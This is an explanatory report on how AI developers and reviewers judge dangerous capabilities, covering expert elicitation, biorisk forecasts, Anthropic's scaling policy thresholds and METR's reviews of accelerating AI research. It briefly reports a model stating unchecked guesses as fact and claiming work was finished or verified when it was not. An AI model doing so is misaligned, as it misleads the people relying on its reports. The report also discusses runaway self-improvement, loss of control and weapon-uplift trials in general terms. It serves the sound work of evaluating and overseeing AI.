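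Nuclear engineers faced similar doubts. In 1975 a US government study estimated the risk of reactor accidents from chains of equipment failures and human errors. Critics said it understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. That March, a small leak and a series of operator errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had found that small failures of this kind contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, so its ranking of dangers was useful even though its totals were in dispute. AI risk models may prove useful in the same way, but their builders have less data than the nuclear engineers, who could count how often pumps and valves failed. Nobody can run attackers through repeated trials, and the AI changes every few months.

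## How far can expert judgement be trusted?

Experts supply many of the numbers in risk models, and developers also consult them when the available tests can't answer a question. Developers ask biologists whether a route to a weapon is plausible, and what a model that scores high on a virology test would let a novice do in a real laboratory. They ask forecasters how likely an epidemic is, and their own researchers whether a model could replace a colleague. These questions require different knowledge, so someone who answers one well may be a poor judge of another.

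### How structured elicitation works

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. Organisers start with a question precise enough that everyone will later agree on the answer, and such questions are hard to write. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because the models had already been released. If the question had been worded less precisely, people could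 have argued about whether the forecast had come true.

Each expert then makes a private estimate, so that nobody copies the first or most senior person to speak. The organisers circulate the estimates and reasons without names. The experts revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine these into a single number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Anonymity helps with anchoring, the pull of a number somebody has already heard, but it can't correct a leading question or an unrepresentative panel.

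Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of some disaster. All the numbers are invented.

| Expert | Private estimate | Revised estimate | Known answers inside the expert's 90% ranges | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.05% | 9 of 10 | 39% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 8 of 10 | 16% |
| C | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6 of 10 | 1% |
| D | 1% | 0.8% | 9 of 10 | 39% |
| E | 10% | 3% | 7 of 10 | 4% |

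The median of the private estimates is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%, nearly all of it due to E. Without E's estimate, the mean would have been 0.35%. Using the median keeps one eccentric estimate from distorting the result, but it also discounts the one person who may have noticed something. After the discussion, the median is still 0.3%, but the mean has fallen to 0.9%. A developer using the mean with a limit of 1% would have acted before the discussion but not after it.

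The last two columns illustrate Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each of these questions, experts are asked to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. In this simplified version, an expert's weight is proportional to the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly or worse. The chance is 65% for an expert whose ranges contain nine answers out of ten, 26% for eight, 7% for seven and 1.3% for six. The weighted mean of the revised estimates is 0.5%. Cooke's full method also rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise experts could score well by giving ranges too wide to miss.

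Two more misses cut an expert's weight to about a ninth, though with only ten questions, two misses can easily be bad luck. The questions with known answers also have to come from a neighbouring subject, because nobody has a set of completed weapons projects to ask about.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then answered again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

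| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not expect AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030. The Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, based on a comparison the Institute ran with SecureBio after the survey. The Institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the survey's conditions by giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

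AI passing the test doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%. A person who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of passing, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. For such a person, a pass would be a sign that AI had advanced much faster than expected. But AI may have passed early because the test was easier than the experts thought, in which case the pass is much weaker evidence of danger.

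The table suggests that the experts may have read too much into the test. They estimated a higher risk if a model scored well on written questions than if half of all non-experts could actually make influenza. This could be reasonable, because a model that can troubleshoot virology in general might also help with pathogens worse than influenza. But the test doesn't measure whether anyone can use the model's advice.

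### Checking forecasts against a laboratory trial

Active Site's laboratory trial with novices gave the Institute a chance to check this kind of judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of participants would complete all three core tasks. The figures are group medians.

| Group | With internet only | With AI models |
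|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The same community had expected AI to need five more years to pass the virology test, and now expected too much from it in the laboratory. Experts can therefore underestimate how soon AI will reach a score and still be too quick to assume that the score will matter.

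Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists were the least accurate group, but their accuracy depended on what they were forecasting. They badly overestimated how well novices would do, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. On uplift, meaning how much models would help, they were no further off than the other groups. Their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The groups were also small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

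Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. That seems reasonable, since the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

Respondents also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%, which means respondents expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to about double the risk. No trial can show how laboratory uplift translates into outbreak risk, because that depends on how many people would want to cause an outbreak and what else would stop them.

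Respondents also agreed much more in the second survey. They were asked what a repeat of the trial in 2026 would find for novices with models. The median answer was 7%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The respondents had all just seen the same result and one another's forecasts, so they probably started from the same number. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that newer models would help so little.

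### How well do experts predict AI progress?

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, in which 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of those outcomes was an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

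Forecasters who were too cautious on other questions were too optimistic about green technology, so simply adjusting their numbers upward would not correct all their errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Pooling helped in the tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not beat a simple extension of past trends. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports more broadly that pooled forecasts often beat experts. The tournament also gives little evidence that accuracy on short-term questions will show whom to believe on long-term ones. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters had much the same views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so weighting by accuracy, as Cooke's method does, would hardly have changed the pooled estimate.

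More recent forecasts have gone out of date faster. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to predict the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected models to complete 8-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030. Models would reach that level in early 2027 if the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, which is METR's older and slower estimate.

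People who work with the measurements every day can be surprised too. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. This was already above the long-run trend of a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast felt much too conservative, and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. METR has since used a longer suite to estimate the best models' horizon at roughly 40 hours, or a working week. That matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast and is well below the new guess, although the two suites differ and the estimate is rough. Cotra seems to have been right to raise the median but may have raised it too far.

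Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in one survey were close on most of the benchmarks. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The exception was the hacking benchmark Cybench, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise describes the pooled forecasts as about right on benchmarks. So a good panel may predict next year's scores reasonably well, but on this evidence a developer should allow a wide margin of error in forecasts of dangerous skills.

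### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

In Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the key question for the 16 respondents was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to choose the same answer, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have ruled out a substantial chance.

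The wording of Anthropic's staff survey also favoured reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer. When Anthropic asked them what they had meant, four moved to the lowest category and one never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But following up only on worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring, because nobody checks whether the other respondents misread the question.

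METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. A developer doesn't have evidence from public use before a release. The blogger thezvi was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey.

In April, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people on Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. If the first answer counts as 100% and the other 13 people all put the chance at zero, the average would still be 17%, though the median would be zero. Anthropic judged the results consistent with the model not being a replacement for such staff. It suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, which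 it did not do this time.

METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, a record of how much each person had used the model, and either a "less than 1%" option or a free choice of percentage. A larger sample is feasible, since Anthropic got answers from 132 engineers and researchers for a study of how they use Claude. That study asked people about their own daily work, which they know much better than what a model might do with better tools. They can be wrong even about their own work, as developers have been about whether AI speeds them up.

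### Why a panel can agree and still be wrong

Weather forecasters find out daily whether they were right, but people who estimate the risk of rare events get almost no such feedback. An event with a yearly risk of 0.3%, for example, happens about once in 330 years. Forecasters can practise on related questions, but the tournament suggests that their performance on these reveals little about their long-range views.

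Experts also share sources, and averaging doesn't remove an error that they all make. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. For 46 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.6 people. At 0.5 it is about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for biological risk, but people who read the same papers and attend the same workshops are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Discussion between rounds probably raises the correlation, even when it also corrects misunderstandings.

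Few experts know both the threat and the models well. A virologist may never have spent a week learning to get good work out of a model, and METR doubts that even AI staff can judge the best possible performance of models they have hardly used. Anthropic partly addresses this by pairing biologists with specialists in language models. Superforecasters can lack both kinds of knowledge. Their forecasts were closest to the result on the laboratory trial, where base rates helped, but they did worse than experts on AI progress.

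Conflicts of interest and secrecy also limit how far expert judgement can be trusted. An AI company's staff may hold shares in it, and a finding of danger could delay the product they have been working on. Outside biosecurity researchers may have the opposite incentive, because their grants depend on the perceived threat. Outsiders also lack the company's internal data, and biologists can't always explain in public why they consider a route to harm plausible. When secrecy restricts what a panel can publish, its reasons are the first thing withheld, although they are often its most useful output.

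### Judgement that others can check

Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that nobody can build safety standards on opaque judgement. The piece concerns the risk of humans losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would instead have outside investigators produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would then have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but not that they judged a hard scientific question correctly.

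Publication would let companies learn in detail what their competitors do, which they can seldom share privately for legal reasons. It would also involve scientists who could be harmed by a disaster and who gain much less from speed than company employees do. Finally, it would let people judge the evaluators, because when an evaluator releases only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient.

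Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview is an example of what Cotra objects to. The company based its view that the model can't replace its researchers mainly on the judgement of one senior official, who had talked to employees and watched them work. It called this judgement informed but said it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". In June it did somewhat better with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, by reviewing 886 ordinary uses and publishing examples of failures, with counts. In 41 cases the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. Outsiders can at least argue about whether a competent researcher would do such things, though they still can't see how much of the model's other work was excellent.

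Openness has limits, as Cotra partly concedes. METR did not release the prompts and code from one of its own investigations, and some of the evidence on weapons would help an attacker. Even full access would not remove the need for judgement, as METR found with Anthropic's unredacted evidence on research speed. The formal tests can't replace judgement either, since recent models exceed the best human results on Anthropic's automated research tasks. A developer that refused to use judgement would have to stop or release the model on an unwritten assumption.

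### What to ask experts

Experts seem most reliable when they are criticising a specific piece of work. In one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5, non-expert teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. It would have been hard to find those gaps with an automated test, because a marking key covers only the mistakes its writers thought of.

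Another exercise in the same system card produced an expert estimate with weaker support. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in language models. Graders estimated that the protocols these teams produced with the model in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team did the work without AI, so the graders had to imagine how long it would take, and nobody carried out the protocols to see whether they worked. A trial with a comparison group would better show both how much time the model saves and whether the protocols work.

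Staff are likewise more reliable when describing a model's failures than when estimating how likely it is to replace them. When asked where Mythos Preview fell short of an entry-level colleague, Anthropic's employees mentioned managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work. Few benchmarks measure any of these abilities, so testers can use the answers to decide which tests to build next.

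Experts can also say in advance which results would change their minds. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, removing most of the disagreement. A superhuman score on a set of day-long tasks would hardly have changed either group's forecast. The sample was tiny, and some participants understood the question differently, but the result is a good reason to fund a few month-long tests before many more short ones.

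For predicting dates and scores, a trend line is at least as good as an expert panel and much cheaper. The yearly risk of an epidemic has no trend line or test, so a developer has to use the experts' estimate or rely on an unstated one of its own. Comparisons between the experts' estimates are probably safer to use than the absolute levels. The biology experts thought that safeguards and DNA screening together would remove about two-thirds of the risk in a world where half of all non-experts can make influenza. If their estimates with and without these measures are too high or too low by the same factor, that fraction is still right.

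## How do developers and reviewers reach a verdict when tests cannot settle it?

In February 2026 Anthropic said its biology tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", because it could no longer conclude from the results that the risk was either low or high. It responded by adding stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model needed them. This protected its own models but did little to persuade competitors and governments to take similar steps, because Anthropic couldn't tell them for certain that the danger had arrived.

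Anthropic had hoped to use its policy for some of that persuasion. The first version, in 2023, consisted of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic expected that it could clearly show others when a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, some models came close to a threshold and nobody could tell whether they had crossed it.

### From preset tests to argued reports

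Anthropic gave up preset tests and safeguards in two stages, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024, it stopped choosing its decisive tests in advance and began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It reasoned that a fixed test could miss a new danger or trigger well before the real danger appeared, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped its sixfold safety buffer that month because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise number. In February 2026, it stopped listing the specific safeguards that future models would need and began publishing Risk Reports.

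Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together, including some that only its staff use. For each danger, the company describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, and uses these to justify a rating such as "low". Staff experts write the draft and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, have to approve it only if the argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

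The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. If Anthropic concludes that its models are below the threshold, it therefore has no duty to let anyone check that conclusion. The Trust can ask for a review, but it did not for the August report. METR reviewed parts of both the year's reports by agreement with Anthropic.

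Critics think the new system gives up the main benefit of the old one. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if-then commitments were meant to settle the response before a company had a release to protect. Mowshowitz now expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. Ratings such as "low" and "very low" also have no strict definition, so readers can't check whether a rating is correct.

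In 2025, the AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It now covers models that could replace the company's entire research staff. Anthropic may well be right that replacing junior staff is not the danger it should worry about most. But it made the change as its models were approaching the old threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

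Still, the old tests would not have worked for long, because every new model would by now pass a fixed set of short tests that a developer committed to in 2023. A report that argues for its verdict can draw on forecasts, staff experience and evidence from use, which matter most for abilities that take months to show, but readers have to be able to follow the argument. When Anthropic cited a staff survey on productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details such as the wording of the question and how long people had spent on it. It also asked Anthropic to state its own estimate of the speed-up, even if it had to redact some of the reasons.

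### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, models reach the AI research threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

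Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, the computing power used in training grows threefold and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective growth is then 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Progress at twice the rate means two normal years in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. Someone who simply doubled 9 to get 18 would set the threshold far too low. In general, if effective growth over a year is G, the rate relative to normal is

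ln(G) / ln(9)

which gives 2 for 81-fold growth but only 1.3 for 18-fold.

If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling overall progress therefore requires research on methods to go three times as fast. If labour counts for 55% of that research and computing power for 45%, as in the earlier calculation, each researcher would have to become about 7.4 times as productive (3^(1/0.55)).

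Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate a gain of four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Such self-reports have been unreliable before, so their agreement with Cotra's estimate isn't strong confirmation. But the calculation shows that a company could automate much of its researchers' work and still be below the threshold.

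Anthropic revised the definition in July to address the case where AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slow down, so the total pace stays the same. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the gains from AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define in measurable terms. It also means a company could depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold.

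Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of something much worse. In the passage of the August report that Mowshowitz quotes, the most acute danger is effective growth of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. In Anthropic's example, where normal growth is 9-fold, a thousandfold is about 3.1 times the normal rate (ln 1,000 / ln 9) and ten-billionfold is about 10.5 times, so the low end of the range is not very far beyond a doubling. The 9-fold figure is only an illustration, but if it is roughly right, a company that waits until it is sure of a doubling may not have much time left.

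### METR's May review

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) listed the following evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard software-repair problems | Solved 21 of 45 on average |
| Tasks in improving machine-learning code | At or near the maximum on most |
| Small research projects | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher |
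| Survey of 16 staff | Median estimate that the model doubled productivity (range 30% to 700% more), but no respondent counted as saying it could soon replace an entry-level researcher |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

The two research suites could no longer rule anything out, so the verdict rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR agreed, but was uncertain whether that was enough to call the risk low. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

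METR accepted the verdict of "very low" only because of evidence from after Opus 4.6 was released, and would probably have rejected it on the report alone. When METR published its review on 8 May, the model had been out for about three months, and Anthropic had announced a more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### What Anthropic reported in August

The next Risk Report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that one of them, an internal model called "Model 2", was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and that the company did not plan to release it. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this verdict as noticeably less confident than before, because the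 best task-based tests were saturated.

Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved at work. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The score is useful evidence about full replacement but much weaker evidence about acceleration, which could become dramatic while people still handle the problems that models can't solve.

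Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than a doubling. METR had access to a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

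The public wording was compatible with the private estimate, but it made a close judgment sound clear-cut. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are consistent, since a warning should come before the danger. But a reader who saw only the August rating of "low" could easily have missed the warning.

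### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and used several kinds of evidence:

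- scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, for both released and unreleased models
- data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI
- employee surveys
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and its forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The table converts the published estimates into yearly growth using the 9-fold rate from Anthropic's example, which was not measured.

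| Estimate | Pace relative to before | Effective growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from alternative analyses | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Highest result from alternative analyses | 2.9 | 585-fold |

The main estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat this as a probability range, the chance that the pace had at least doubled is 37% with 1.9 as the centre, or 56% with the middle of the interval as the centre. These figures leave out the uncertainty about which analysis is right.

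The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from better measurement. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would distort the comparison. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outside forecaster using the same method without access to those models would have found less acceleration and thought the threshold further away.

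METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Counting only AI's share would reduce the main estimate from 1.9 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic's policy doesn't require this subtraction, because automation need only account for a substantial part of the doubling.

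Much of the support for these judgements is missing from the public version. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster. Cotra notes that the missing parts include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, and Mowshowitz notes that they also include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which steps they have to take on trust. One reason to trust them is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

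METR's independence has improved but is not complete. Anthropic could veto publication of the May review, and it still had that right over a lighter review of a different section of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Under the terms METR describes for the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them, the Associated Press reports (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

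People who read much of the same evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In a filing for the share sale that week, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted parts, thought it already had. Both were applying the definition in version 3.4 of the policy, which does not specify how sure Anthropic has to be of a doubling. If a doubling only has to be plausible, the models had crossed the threshold by July. If the central estimate has to reach two, the index put them just short even in October. If Anthropic needs 95% confidence, the models could be far past a doubling before it declares one.

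### A verdict on biological weapons

Anthropic can measure the pace of its own research, though with a delay. It can't observe anyone's weapons project, so its verdicts on biology depend much more on indirect evidence.

Anthropic's policy sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use one. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude without its safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. The second score was about 2.5 times the first, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times. A score of 70%, well within the margin of error, would have reached that limit. But every participant made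 critical mistakes, and the trial tested only planning, not laboratory work.

Anthropic added the stricter safeguards anyway in May 2025, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that Opus 4 needed them. It didn't have to decide whether 2.5 was really different from 2.8. The safeguards are mostly filters that block dangerous requests, controls against theft of the model, and exemptions for users Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic found the cost of these safeguards reasonable.

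The threshold for new weapons is harder to test. Since May 2026 it has depended on whether a well-resourced team could use a model instead of having to recruit from the few hundred leading specialists. In a realistic trial, a skilled team would try to design a new weapon, and success would itself be dangerous. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on expert red-teaming, automated tests, and trials in which people planned virology work or a biological catastrophe. In February it had rated the risk of new weapons from Opus 4.6 as low, but "with substantial uncertainty".

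Mowshowitz considers models replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. For example, a model might let an ordinary team test many more designs even if it didn't match a leading specialist at any step. Mowshowitz also expects some abilities and tendencies to change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic raises the same concern in the August report's section on misaligned AI. If that happened in biology, a correct verdict on one model would be poor evidence about the next model.

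Flawed safeguards can also undermine a verdict. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, relying partly on its filters. In August it disclosed that it had missed a gap in those filters for eleven months, which no test of the model's biology skills could have revealed. It raised the February rating to low.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

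The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A group of senior safety staff weighs test results and expert opinion and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken the same precautionary step two months earlier.

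The two companies differ more on AI research. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. A company could therefore clearly pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level, although OpenAI's High level is easier to reach. Comparing verdicts across companies requires comparing the definitions first.

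Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels it considers dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that a later version might do so within months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. An alert threshold lets a developer act on an ambiguous result without having to call the model "safe" or "dangerous". But this approach requires tests that work between the two levels, and hardly any exist for months-long projects.

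Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires developers to gather information beyond tests of the model, such as records of past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts of technical trends. Developers must also model how each serious risk could lead to harm and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. They then compare the estimate with criteria set in advance, leaving a safety margin for the limits of the evidence.

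After release, developers keep collecting evidence from sources such as users' reports and outside evaluators, and they report serious incidents to the authorities. This is especially useful for abilities that no pre-release test can show. But the code lets developers write their own criteria and express risk in numbers or in words, so two companies could follow it properly and reach different verdicts from the same test results.

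### The cost of false alarms

A developer that can't settle whether a model is dangerous can still compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability. Let F be the cost of adding a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, and M the net harm from leaving it out when it was needed. Adding the safeguard is the better choice if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

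p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous capability would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance that the model has it exceeds 1%. If a miss would be only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. This ratio varies between safeguards, so they call for different levels of evidence. A developer therefore doesn't have to reach a single verdict before acting, and at a 5% chance it might add filters and tighten security but not yet halt a research programme.

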